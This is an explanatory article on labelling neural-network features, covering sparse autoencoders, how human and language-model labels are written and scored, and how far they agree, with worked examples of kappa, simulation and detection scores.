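# Human and automated labels for neural network features: how far they agree and whether they help people

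## What a feature label is and how people and models write one

A feature label is a short text that describes what a unit inside a neural network responds to. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of the field by Feldhus and Kopf, gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples. Researchers wrote the first labels by hand. Language models now write most labels, usually from different material and under different rules than a person does.

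### The units that get a label

A language model breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is one position in such a list. Feldhus and Kopf define it more exactly as one of the intermediate dimensions of a layer's feed-forward block (the part that processes each token on its own). In their definition, a neuron fires on a token when its activation there is positive.

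Neurons are easy to isolate, so researchers started with them. But one neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text, which is called polysemanticity. A visitor to Neuronpedia, a public website where people browse features and type in their own labels, described one neuron as "a polysemantic mess". The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over a combination of neurons, and no single sentence sums up what one neuron does.

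A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to pull those combinations apart. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector z, in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this version at OpenAI:

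z = TopK(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. Because TopK keeps only k entries for each token, researchers hope each entry will represent one recurring thing in the text. Each entry of z is called a latent and can be labeled. Other researchers collect the activation vectors of many word occurrences, group nearby vectors, and label each group.

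A feature is any unit that gets a label: a neuron, an SAE latent, a direction in activation space, or a cluster of these.

Without a label, a feature is just an index number and a column of activations, and a reader can't tell from "latent 209 of layer 8" what the feature represents. When OpenAI announced its labelling project, it explained that researchers want to look inside models because a model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) add that knowing the features helps people anticipate a model's behaviour and intervene on it. They cite researchers who used labels to find how a model encodes protein structures, and others who reconstructed the chain of features behind a medical diagnosis.

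### From corpus to label

An invented feature fires on the word "stop" after "don't" and, a little more weakly, after "can't" and "won't". It is based on a real "don't stop" neuron, which *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits a team member with discovering. Whoever has to label the invented feature does not know at the start what makes it fire.

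Labeling features begins with a corpus. For *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through their models in 256-token pieces and recorded where each SAE latent fired. Some features drop out at this stage. In an SAE with 131,000 latents per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents never fired on that text, and 30% fired 200 times or fewer.

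Exemplars are the inputs shown to whoever writes the label, usually those on which the feature fires most strongly. For the invented feature, they might include "please don't stop now", "they don't stop at red lights" and "I can't stop laughing". Paulo and colleagues took 40 exemplars per latent, each 32 tokens long.

A person or a model then reads the exemplars and writes down what they have in common. A language model that does this is called the explainer. Paulo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Their prompt put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the latent fired and listed the strength of each firing after the exemplar. They instructed the explainer to write one short description of the pattern, without listing alternative readings, and allowed it to ignore uninformative exemplars.

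The last step is to test the label on new inputs. A reader who has only the label predicts where the feature will fire, and the researchers compare the predictions with the recorded activations. Bills and colleagues had a language model guess the activation on every token and correlated its guesses with the recorded values (the simulation score). Paulo and colleagues also ask for a simpler yes-or-no judgment of whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage (the detection score).

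### Too broad, too narrow, right

Suppose the test for the invented feature has twenty new snippets. The feature fires in ten of them, of which six contain "don't stop", two "can't stop" and two "won't stop". It does not fire in the other ten, of which five contain an ordinary "stop" ("the bus stop", "stop the car") and five do not contain the word. Recall is the share of firing snippets that a label covers, and precision is the share of covered snippets in which the feature fires.

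| Label | Firing snippets covered | Silent snippets covered | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" (too broad) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 100% | 67% |
| "Stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 60% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't", "can't" or "won't" (right) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses nearly the same pair of mistakes to explain why a label needs checking in both directions. The broad label fails only if the test contains the right counterexamples. If the ten snippets on which the feature does not fire were replaced with ten random passages from the web, quite possibly none would contain "stop", and the label "the word 'stop'" would get a perfect result. Gao and colleagues report that a label covering every "stop" earned a high score under the 2023 method, and they expect this kind of failure to get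 worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. EleutherAI tried drawing its counterexamples from passages on which similar features fire. This test is harder and fairer, but the group left the results in an appendix because its method did not properly account for features that fire together.

The choice of exemplars affects how broad a label is. If the ten strongest exemplars of the invented feature all read "don't stop", the narrow label is the obvious one to write. Paulo and colleagues show this effect with a real latent. Their explainer wrote a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, when given only the top exemplars. When given exemplars from across the whole range of activation, it wrote a broader label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A language model sorted 74% of new passages correctly with the first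 label and 93% with the second.

Wider sampling does not always produce a better label, however. Another latent fired on text about food, often leftovers, and a label based on the top exemplars sorted 89% of passages correctly. A label based on random exemplars described words near prepositions and articles, and it sorted only 54% correctly, hardly better than guessing.

### Where the human and automated routes differ

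Automated pipelines fix the number of exemplars in advance, but the number varies. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 inputs and gave GPT-4 the top 20, according to *Automated Interpretability* (2024), course notes by Atkinson and Feucht. Boggust and colleagues describe two standard recipes, one with the top five exemplars and one with the top 20, and use ten for their own method. The prompts differ too. In the five-exemplar recipe, the explainer sees every token listed with its activation and completes the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". In the 20-exemplar recipe, it sees readable text with the firing tokens marked and writes a description.

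A person using a feature browser can scroll through as many examples as she likes and look at other statistics. If she has access to the model, she can also type in text such as "won't stop", see whether the feature fires, and change her label. Human labellers seem to work by trial and error. One Neuronpedia commenter apologised for "spamming answers" on a single neuron while experimenting, and complained that GPT's label for it missed something important. Hired labellers have less freedom; Bills and colleagues, for example, had contractors work from written instructions.

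The standard explainer writes a label in one pass and cannot check it. EleutherAI found that giving an explainer more information about a feature, or asking it to reason step by step, tended to produce vaguer labels.

More recent systems let the model run its own tests. In *SAGE* (2025), one language model proposes labels, another writes texts to test them, a third reads the resulting activations, and a fourth decides whether to keep, reject or refine each label. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent writes 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 matched inputs that should not, then revises the label based on the failures. One first draft described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting but missed that the feature fired on informal French, which the agent found while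 revising the label.

Their main result is less persuasive than that example. A revised label ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four revised labels competed against one first draft, and if all five were equally good, a revised label would still rank first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the first draft ranked first for 37% of features, well above the 20% expected by chance. These figures don't show whether a typical revision improves on the first draft.

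Whether a labeller can run tests therefore depends on the set-up, and a model can be allowed to run them as well as a person. Atkinson and Feucht describe one vision study, of a system called MAIA, in which the human labellers received the same prompt and tools as the model. Few comparisons are this careful. When human labels do better or worse than automated ones, the cause may be the exemplars or the instructions and have little to do with who wrote the label.

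### Why the field automated

Labeling every feature by hand would take too long. Suppose a person needs five minutes per feature, which is a guess, and messy features would probably take longer. One person working full time would then need about five and a half years to label an SAE with 131,000 latents, which covers only a single layer. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, which would take more than 600 years at the same pace. EleutherAI measured about three seconds per label for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters running on one graphics card, so that setup could label the 131,000 latents in under five days.

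Automated labels are also cheaper than human ones. EleutherAI estimated that running its pipeline on 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 at prices of 30 July 2024, against roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. The pipeline's cost works out to less than a tenth of a cent per feature, which no human labeller can match.

In 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. By the time *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* appeared in 2026, automatic labelling was the normal practice, and researchers often began interpretability work with directories of features. However, Boggust and colleagues note that recent work on circuits, which are groups of features that act together, still needed skilled people to relabel features by hand.

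The evidence comparing human and automated labels also includes far fewer human ones. In EleutherAI's comparison, models labelled 350 features and one researcher labelled 35, so the human result has much wider error bars.

### Three questions about a label

People who ask whether automated labels are "as good as" human ones may mean one of three things. The first is whether two labels mean the same thing, which researchers check by comparing the texts or with a chance-corrected measure of agreement such as kappa. The second is whether a label fits its feature. The third is whether having the label helps a person do a task better than they would without it.

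Two labels can agree with each other and still fit the feature poorly. Suppose a person and an explainer see the same ten exemplars of the invented feature, all of them "don't stop", and both write "'stop' after 'don't'". Their labels match, but both miss four of the ten firing snippets in the test above. Labellers who work from the same skewed sample tend to make the same mistake, so high agreement is weak evidence of accuracy unless the exemplars were good.

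Fit is harder to measure than the table suggests, because the result of a real test depends on more than the label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) object that the usual procedure makes it hard to separate how interpretable a feature is from how its label was written and tested. The invented feature could score poorly because its label is bad or because the model doing the test handles negation badly. A messier feature could also score poorly because no short sentence fits it.

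A label can also fit well without being helpful. For example, a correct label may not help someone predict what the language model writes after "don't stop", because it describes what makes the feature fire, not how the feature then affects the output. The two can differ: EleutherAI found a feature that fired on a mix of function words and punctuation but raised the probability of "she" and "her". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates, with little or no sign that those neurons had the causal role the labels implied.

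An accurate label can mislead its reader even when the task is only to predict when the feature fires. Boggust and colleagues had people work with the label of a feature that fires on variants of "expected to". The label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One participant relied on this and offered a sentence that contained the phrase without anticipating anything, thinking the feature should not fire on it, but it fired strongly.

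Testing whether a label helps people requires a baseline, which the other two questions do not. A person who has just read ten snippets containing "don't stop" can probably predict quite well when the feature will fire, even without a label. If so, the correct label adds nothing for that person, and only a study that includes a group without labels would reveal this. Ratings by human judges don't show whether a label helps. In the most common form of human evaluation, according to Feldhus and Kopf, people see strongly activating examples and judge whether a label is a correct and plausible summary, which is still a question about fit.

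## How far labels agree: person with person and person with model

If two careful people label the same feature differently, a model cannot match both. A model's labels may therefore match a person's poorly because people disagree with each other, so it makes sense to look first at how far people agree.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It can look high for a bad reason: two people who answer "yes" to almost everything will agree most of the time, even if neither has looked at the items. Kappa corrects for this:

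κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own proportion of yes and no answers but gave them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 features is coherent, meaning that its exemplars have something in common.

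| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 80 | 8 |
| First annotator: no | 7 | 5 |

The two annotators agree on 85 of the 100 features, so raw agreement is 0.85. The first annotator answers yes 88 times and the second 87 times, so chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13, or about 0.78. Kappa is only about 0.31 because the annotators mostly rejected different features. In the table, 20 features were rejected by at least one annotator, but only five by both.

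Another pair might also agree on 85 features, but with 43 joint yeses and 42 joint noes. Their chance agreement would be 0.50 and their kappa 0.70. The same number of disagreements can therefore give a low or a fairly high kappa, depending on how evenly the answers split between yes and no, so it helps to know both raw agreement and kappa.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss's kappa measures it among larger groups. Many papers grade the result on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Its cut-offs, which are only a convention, class 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial".

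### Three people and 279 clusters

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi, Khan and colleagues had three annotators judge 279 features of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The features were chosen at random from 1,000 clusters of final-layer activation vectors, which came from roughly 210,000 word occurrences in news text. The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with the sentences its words came from.

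They answered two questions with yes, no or "can't judge". The first was whether the cluster is meaningful, that is, whether its words share some relation of meaning, grammar or spelling. The second was whether the cluster and its nearest neighbour would make a meaningful group if combined. Of the 279 clusters, 243 counted as meaningful.

Average raw agreement was 0.917 on whether a cluster is meaningful and 0.821 on whether two clusters belong together. Yet kappa was slightly lower for the first question, at 0.61 against 0.64. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.79 for the first question and 0.50 for the second. Chance agreement is higher for the first question because most clusters are meaningful.

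Both kappas count as substantial, but they probably overstate how much the annotators agreed with one another. Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator not with the other annotators but with the consolidated answer, which was the one that stood after the team had resolved any disagreements. An annotator will tend to match an answer that their own vote helped to settle.

The kappa of 0.61 does not measure how well two people agree, and a rough calculation shows that kappa between two annotators could be much lower. Suppose the consolidated answer was the majority vote of the three annotators. An annotator would then differ from it only when the other two outvoted her. Each annotator differed on about 8.3% of clusters, so about a quarter of the clusters must have split two to one, and two annotators picked at random would have agreed on about 83%. With chance agreement near 79%, kappa between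 them would be around 0.2. It could be higher if the team settled disagreements in some other way.

The agreement figures also cover only the yes-or-no answers. Annotators who called a cluster meaningful had to name it too, but Dalvi and colleagues did not calculate agreement on the names. The names are hierarchical tags, such as "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and a cluster could get several. The annotators produced 183 distinct labels according to the paper's appendix, but 174 according to its main text.

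After each round, the annotators received the list of labels accepted so far and could choose from it. This prevents trivial differences such as "ice hockey" against "hockey (ice)", but it also makes later labels depend on earlier ones. If two annotators had given a cluster the same name, they might not both have thought of it without the list.

Some sets of human labels are partly automatic. *ConceptX* (2022), a framework for the same kind of annotation, first matches clusters automatically to known linguistic categories such as parts of speech, so that people don't have to label those clusters. Comparing a model's labels with the finished set would then partly mean comparing one program with another.

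### When a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

People agreed far less on a subtler question in *From Directions to Regions*. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divide a language model's activation space into regions, then find ten directions within each region along which the activations vary. One region in Gemma 2 2B, for example, concerns sleep. One of its directions promotes words such as "apnea" and "insomnia", and another promotes "slept", "sleeps" and "SLEEP".

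For each direction, graduate students in language processing read the 12 most extreme contexts at either end. They wrote a short description of what each group shared and classified the pattern as semantic or syntactic. To decide between the two, the instructions suggested imagining a paraphrase of the text. The pattern is semantic if the paraphrase would still belong in the group, and syntactic otherwise. This is difficult for a group like "slept", "sleeps" and "SLEEP", which a reader could reasonably see as a topic or as forms of a single word.

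On 58 of these directions, the mean kappa between two people was 0.29. Shafran and colleagues call this moderate, although it is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale. GPT-5-mini's mean kappa with the people on the same task was 0.44.

It may seem odd that a model can agree with people better than they agree with each other, but it happens easily if people make careless or idiosyncratic mistakes. Suppose every direction has a right answer, that half the answers are "semantic", and that annotators make their mistakes independently. An annotator who is right with probability p and another who is right with probability q agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Chance agreement is one half, so

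κ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

On these assumptions, a kappa of 0.29 between people means that each person was right about 77% of the time, and a kappa of 0.44 between the model and the people means that the model was right about 91% of the time. Even a perfect annotator would reach a kappa of only 0.54 with these people, so the model's 0.44 is out of a possible 0.54 rather than 1.

The case that the model is more accurate than people depends largely on the assumption that labelers make mistakes independently, which may well be false. Suppose people rely partly on whether the highlighted words look alike, and the model relies on that entirely. The model would then agree with each person more than people agree with each other, even where the words' appearance is misleading. Without the right answers to compare against, the kappas cannot show whether the model is more accurate or only applies a common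 habit more consistently.

The sample is also small, at 58 items, so the standard error of a single pair's kappa is roughly 0.13, nearly as large as the 0.15 gap between people and model. In a further test, Shafran and colleagues left out one person at a time and checked whether the model or that person agreed better with the others. The model passed all three comparisons, though with an allowance in its favor, which they set at 0.1. This is decent evidence that GPT-5-mini can replace one student on this classification, which is what they wanted to know before using it on many more directions.

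In a second task, three people without special expertise read 25 contexts from each of 29 regions and classified the region as broad or narrow. They agreed perfectly with each other and with the model. The instructions almost decided the answer by giving a rule that people and models can both follow: a region is narrow if the highlighted token is always the same, and broad if the tokens vary within a theme. Agreement was 1.0 on this task and 0.29 on the other, which suggests that consistency depends heavily on how much the question leaves to judgement.

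Neither task measures agreement about wording. The students also wrote descriptions, but the kappas measure agreement only on categories, so two students could both choose "semantic" with quite different topics in mind.

### Comparing the wording of two labels

Kappa requires a fixed list of possible answers. When people write labels in their own words, few will be identical, and an exact comparison would count "'stop' after 'don't'" and "'stop' following 'don't'" as a disagreement. Comparing free-text labels therefore requires a measure of how close they are.

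The simplest measure of agreement is word overlap, which is the number of words two labels share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The invented feature from the previous section, which fires on "stop" after "don't", "can't" or "won't", shows how badly this measure can fail. The table compares three other labels with the right one, both by word overlap and by overlap in the test snippets they cover.

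| Label compared with "'stop' after 'don't', 'can't' or 'won't'" | Word overlap | Snippets covered by both, out of those covered by either |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" following a negative contraction | 1 of 10 (0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 3 of 6 (0.50) | 6 of 10 |
| The word "stop" | 1 of 8 (0.13) | 10 of 15 |

The first label is nearly a paraphrase but gets the lowest score for word overlap. The second gets the highest score because it reuses the same words, even though it is too narrow.

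Embedding similarity handles paraphrases better. A language model turns each label into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u·v / (|u||v|), measures how similar they are. "After" and "following" have similar vectors, so swapping them barely changes the score. Embedding similarity is less good at detecting differences of breadth. "The word 'stop'" and "'stop' after 'don't'" will probably score as close because they concern the same word, though only the first covers "stop" in "bus stop". The cosine is also the same in either order, so it can't show which label is broader. No particular value separates labels that mean the same thing from labels that don't.

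Dalvi and colleagues found two neighbouring clusters of decimal numbers in BERT, one used for percentages and the other for sums of money. "Decimal numbers" is a correct label for both. It is close in meaning to "percentages", but a reader who has only the broader label could not tell the two clusters apart.

Two labels can also describe different properties of the same feature. Feldhus and Kopf describe patterns ranging from spelling, such as words starting with "anti-", through grammatical roles to topics such as capital cities. A single cluster can fit several points on that range. One of BERT's clusters contains superlative adjectives that all end in "est", so one person might label it "superlative adjectives" and another "words ending in -est". The labels share no words and both are correct for this cluster, but only the first applies to "worst" and only the second to "forest".

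The remaining option is for a person or a language model to read both labels and decide whether they mean the same thing. A reader who knows the subject will recognise paraphrases that word overlap misses, but one who doesn't remember what a term such as "superlative" means may not. Differences in breadth are again harder to judge, because readers will disagree about whether "decimal numbers" is close enough to "percentages". Offering more answers than yes and no, such as "the first is broader" or "they overlap", helps. Because the answers come from a fixed list, kappa can measure how far the readers agree.

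The last column of the table shows how often both labels agree when applied to the same inputs, regardless of their wording. This is closer to what most researchers care about. But the result depends on the inputs, and random web passages would hide differences in how broad the labels are, just as they do in tests of a single label.

### ChatGPT's labels for BERT clusters

The studies that directly compare human and automated wording mostly test which label is better rather than whether the two mean the same thing, though their results give some evidence on both questions.

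Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, had ChatGPT label BERT clusters that already had human labels, which came from the annotation project of Dalvi and colleagues. Three raters then judged ChatGPT's labels. By majority vote they found 244 of 269 acceptable, or 91%. They also compared each one with the human label for the same cluster:

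| Raters' majority verdict | Clusters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's label is better | 82 | 30% |
| The labels are equally good | 121 | 45% |
| The human label is better | 58 | 22% |
| No majority | 8 | 3% |

ChatGPT's label was at least as good as the human one for 75% of clusters, and the human label was at least as good as ChatGPT's for 67%. The two were probably close, with ChatGPT slightly ahead. Raters preferred one label for 140 clusters, and they chose ChatGPT's for 82 of them. If each choice had been a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty.

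The raters' agreement with each other limits how much we can conclude from the comparison. They agreed more on whether a label was acceptable (kappa 0.71) than on which of two labels was better (kappa 0.56).

A rater could judge two labels equally good even if they described different things. For the cluster of superlatives, for example, a rater could call "superlative adjectives" and "words ending in -est" equally good. It is impossible to tell from the votes how many of the 121 ties were between labels that differed in this way.

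ChatGPT also received only the words in each cluster, while the human annotators saw the sentences as well. The sentences hardly matter for a cluster of city names, but they matter a great deal for decimal numbers, since only the surrounding sentence shows whether "9.6" is a percentage or a sum of money. A model that saw the sentences might have done better. The result is also weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger than ChatGPT was in 2023.

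Mousi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's labels were accurate and "semantically richer" than the human ones. In their error analysis, they also found that ChatGPT was biased toward looking for a shared meaning, even when the words had some other property in common. The human annotators had a similar bias because they were instructed to consider semantics first and syntax second. People and ChatGPT are therefore most likely to agree on semantic labels, and part of that agreement would come from the instructions.

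### Labels for code, and the pull of fuller wording

The model's advantage looks much larger in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025), but the evidence for it is weaker. The researchers clustered the activations of models trained on program code. Senior computer science undergraduates who knew Java labelled 500 clusters from lists of tokens and lines of code. GPT-4o then labelled clusters, and the researchers compared its labels with the students'.

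GPT-4o's first labels were poor, partly because the prompt left out the surrounding code. The model labelled "<" as an opening bracket, for instance, where the symbol marked a type constraint. Sharma and colleagues then added the surrounding code to the prompt, along with rules for cases that had gone wrong and worked examples from clusters that already had labels. The final labels therefore depended a good deal on the human labels they were compared with.

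With the improved prompt, 95.8% of GPT-4o's labels were acceptable. Its syntactic label was better than the human one for 38.4% of clusters, and its semantic tags were better for 83.2%.

Sharma and colleagues say in the main text that "human annotators" gave these ratings, but their appendix describes a questionnaire that a single expert completed. Kappa cannot be calculated with one rater, so it is unknown whether a second expert would have agreed. The questions also called the labels "GPT-4o's" and "human", so the expert apparently knew which was which. If she expected the new prompt to work well, that could have influenced her answers.

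The difference between 38.4% and 83.2% may come partly from ties, so it doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4o understands the meaning of code better than its grammar. A syntactic label often has one obviously correct form. For a cluster of "(", both the student and the model should write "opening parenthesis". The questionnaire allowed the answer "same", but Sharma and colleagues report only how often the expert answered "yes". The other 61.6% of syntactic labels therefore include the ties and can't all be counted as wins for the students.

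A semantic label leaves more room for improvement, and the procedure encouraged the model to use that room. The prompt asked GPT-4o for three to five semantic tags per cluster, and the expert was told to call them superior only if at least three were "really good and better". This threshold makes a "yes" harder to earn, but it also makes the number of tags part of the comparison. If a student wrote one exact tag and the model wrote the same tag plus three other reasonable ones, the expert would probably favor the model.

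More tags are not always more informative. One worked example in the prompt has two variables that hold text while a program assembles it. Its tags are "StringBuilder", "StringBuffer", "Data Aggregation" and "String Concatenation". "String Concatenation" describes what the code does. "Data Aggregation" is also true, but it fits so much other code that a reader who relied on it to recognise the cluster would make mistakes.

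The two comparisons suggest that raters may reward fuller wording, since the model's clearest advantage appears where labels can be longest, and Mousi and colleagues single out richness as a strength. Another explanation may be that the extra words are correct, because a language model has read more about Java libraries and foreign place names than most annotators. Extra words can also do harm, as when the added remark about anticipation misled a participant in the study by Boggust and colleagues. A rater who sees only the words in a cluster has little chance of noticing such harm, because the extra detail usually fits the examples she sees.

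Researchers could test this fairly easily by cutting both labels to the same number of tags, hiding which one came from the model, and asking several raters to choose. If the model's 83% fell to something like the 59% that ChatGPT won among the decided BERT clusters, much of the advantage would have come from length, the rater's expectations, or both.

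## Scoring human and model labels for language-model features

Raters can prefer a label because its wording is fuller, even if it is no more accurate. To avoid this, researchers give each label to a reader, who uses it to predict the feature's activity. The label that leads to better predictions scores higher, even if the two labels have no words in common. In most of the comparisons below, the reader is a language model, called a simulator or a scorer.

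### The simulation score

A simulator predicts each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. According to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Bills and colleagues calculate this prediction by averaging the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one. If the simulator splits its probability roughly evenly between 0 and 10, the prediction is about 5.

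The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions p and the recorded activations t, where p̄ and t̄ are their averages:

r = Σ(t − t̄)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(t − t̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

The invented feature from the first section can serve as an example again. It fires on "stop" after "don't", "can't" or "won't", but suppose that it now fires much more weakly after "can't" and "won't" than after "don't". A simulator uses two different labels to predict its activation on five tokens:

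| Token | True activation | Prediction from "'stop' after 'don't'" | Prediction from "the word 'stop'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "stop" in "the bus stop" | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| "stop" in "don't stop" | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| "and" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "stop" in "won't stop" | 2 | 0 | 5 |

For the precise label, "'stop' after 'don't'", the true values and the predictions both average 2. The products of the paired deviations add up to 60. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the true values and 80 for the predictions, so r = 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97. For the broad label, r = 20 / √(48 × 30), or about 0.53.

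The precise label scores much higher, although it misses one of the feature's two activations. Correlation depends mostly on the largest values, so missing the activation of 2 lowers the score only slightly as long as the simulator gets the 8 roughly right. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so a simulator that predicted 1 where this one predicts 10 would also get 0.97.

The broad label scores lower mainly because the text contains "bus stop". Without that token, its score rises from 0.53 to 0.76. Random text seldom contains such a counterexample, and the usual test adds only a few random texts to those on which the feature fires most strongly. Choi and colleagues, for instance, use 20 strongly activating texts and five random ones. A label that is too broad can therefore score well on the usual test. A label that is too narrow can also score well, because the strongly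 activating texts contain few weak firings.

Bills and colleagues' gold standard, according to Atkinson and Feucht, was to replace the neuron's activations inside the model with the simulated ones and measure how far the model's output changed. This took too much computation for routine use, and they found correlation to be a reasonable proxy.

### The detection score

The detection score is the share of passages where the scorer correctly judges whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. Paulo and colleagues test each label on 100 passages in which the feature fires, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 random passages in which it does not, so guessing would score about 50%.

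If the five tokens in the table came from five separate passages, a scorer would make one mistake with the precise label, on "won't stop", and one with the broad label, on "bus stop". Both labels would therefore score 80%. EleutherAI has instead used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on passages where the feature fires and passages where it is silent. By that measure, the broad label scores 83% and the precise label 75%. The simulation score ranked the precise label higher, and in both tests the reader applied the labels perfectly.

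A label can score well on detection without identifying the right token, because the scorer never has to point to one. Fuzzing, a related test, checks for this by showing the scorer passages with some tokens marked and asking whether the feature fires on those tokens.

The same label can score very differently on fuzzing and detection. Paulo and colleagues discuss a Gemma feature whose label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, and the feature often fires on "is". A scorer given a passage with "is" marked could confirm that the word fitted the label. But almost any passage contains some verb of this kind, so the label didn't help identify the passages where the feature fires.

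A label can also score well on fuzzing and poorly on simulation. The label for another feature, which describes web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A fuzzing scorer only has to distinguish marked web addresses from other marked text, whereas a simulator has to predict which part of the address the feature fires on. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with the simulation score was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. The choice of score could easily change the result of a comparison between human and automated labels.

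### Two comparisons from 2023

In the first comparison, in 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 both to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL and to act as the simulator. Contractors wrote the human labels, after some of the researchers had written an early set. OpenAI reported that even GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans, and took this as a sign of room for improvement. Its announcement gives no score for the human labels, so it is unclear how much better they were.

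Choi and colleagues cite an average score of only 0.151 for GPT-4's labels, and OpenAI itself said that the vast majority scored poorly. A human label could score well above that average and still be a bad guide to the neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, so they may have no good short label. When GPT-4 scores labels, it may find its own phrasing easier to follow than a contractor's, but if so, the result shows that this advantage was too small to make up for worse labels.

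In the same month, *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) reported the opposite result for features of BERT found by dictionary learning, a forerunner of the SAE. In the paper's system, SASC, GPT-3 reads 30 of the three-word phrases that activate a feature most and proposes five labels. For each label, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit it and ten unrelated to it. The label's score is the difference in the feature's average activation between the two sets, in standard deviations, and SASC keeps the highest-scoring label.

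Singh and colleagues compared SASC's labels with 31 human labels that Yun and colleagues had published in 2021. SASC's label scored higher for 61% of the features, and the mean score was 1.6 standard deviations for SASC's labels and 1.0 for the human labels. Singh and colleagues conclude only that SASC's labels "can be of similar quality".

SASC's 61% win rate may overstate its advantage over the human labels. With 31 features, 61% means 19 wins and 12 losses, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. SASC also chose each label because it scored best out of five candidates, whereas Yun and colleagues wrote theirs for their own study two years earlier, before the score existed.

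The test works better for labels that are easy to turn into sentences. The human labels include "repetitive structure detector" and "Unit exchange with parentheses". A person looking at the exemplars would probably understand both, but it is hard to write ten good sentences for either. SASC's labels for the same two features, "versions or translations" and "names of places, people, or things", are much easier to write sentences for, whether or not they are more accurate.

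SASC's score can also favour a label that is too narrow. Suppose the invented feature reaches 8 on "don't stop" and 2 on both "can't stop" and "won't stop". Sentences written from the label "'stop' after 'don't'" would all reach 8. Sentences written from the right label, which covers all three phrases, would average 4 if GPT-3 used each phrase equally often. The right label would get half the score of the narrow one because the score depends only on how strongly the feature fires on text that fits the label, not on the firings that the label leaves out.

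The score is still informative when the features are simple. Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial features with known correct labels, such as "related to math", and SASC recovered 88% of the labels, compared with 75% without the scoring step. But most of these features represented a broad theme or style, and a real feature that depends on one word following another would be a harder test.

### Level on two scores, apart on a third

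EleutherAI concluded in July 2024 that model and human labels were similar, on the basis of the 35 human-labelled GPT-2 features mentioned in the first section. Gonçalo Paulo, one of the researchers on the project, labelled all of them. For their later paper, Paulo and colleagues scored human labels for 100 SAE features. Llama 3.1 70B served as the scorer, and the table gives the median scores:

| Who wrote the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
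|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Nobody (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

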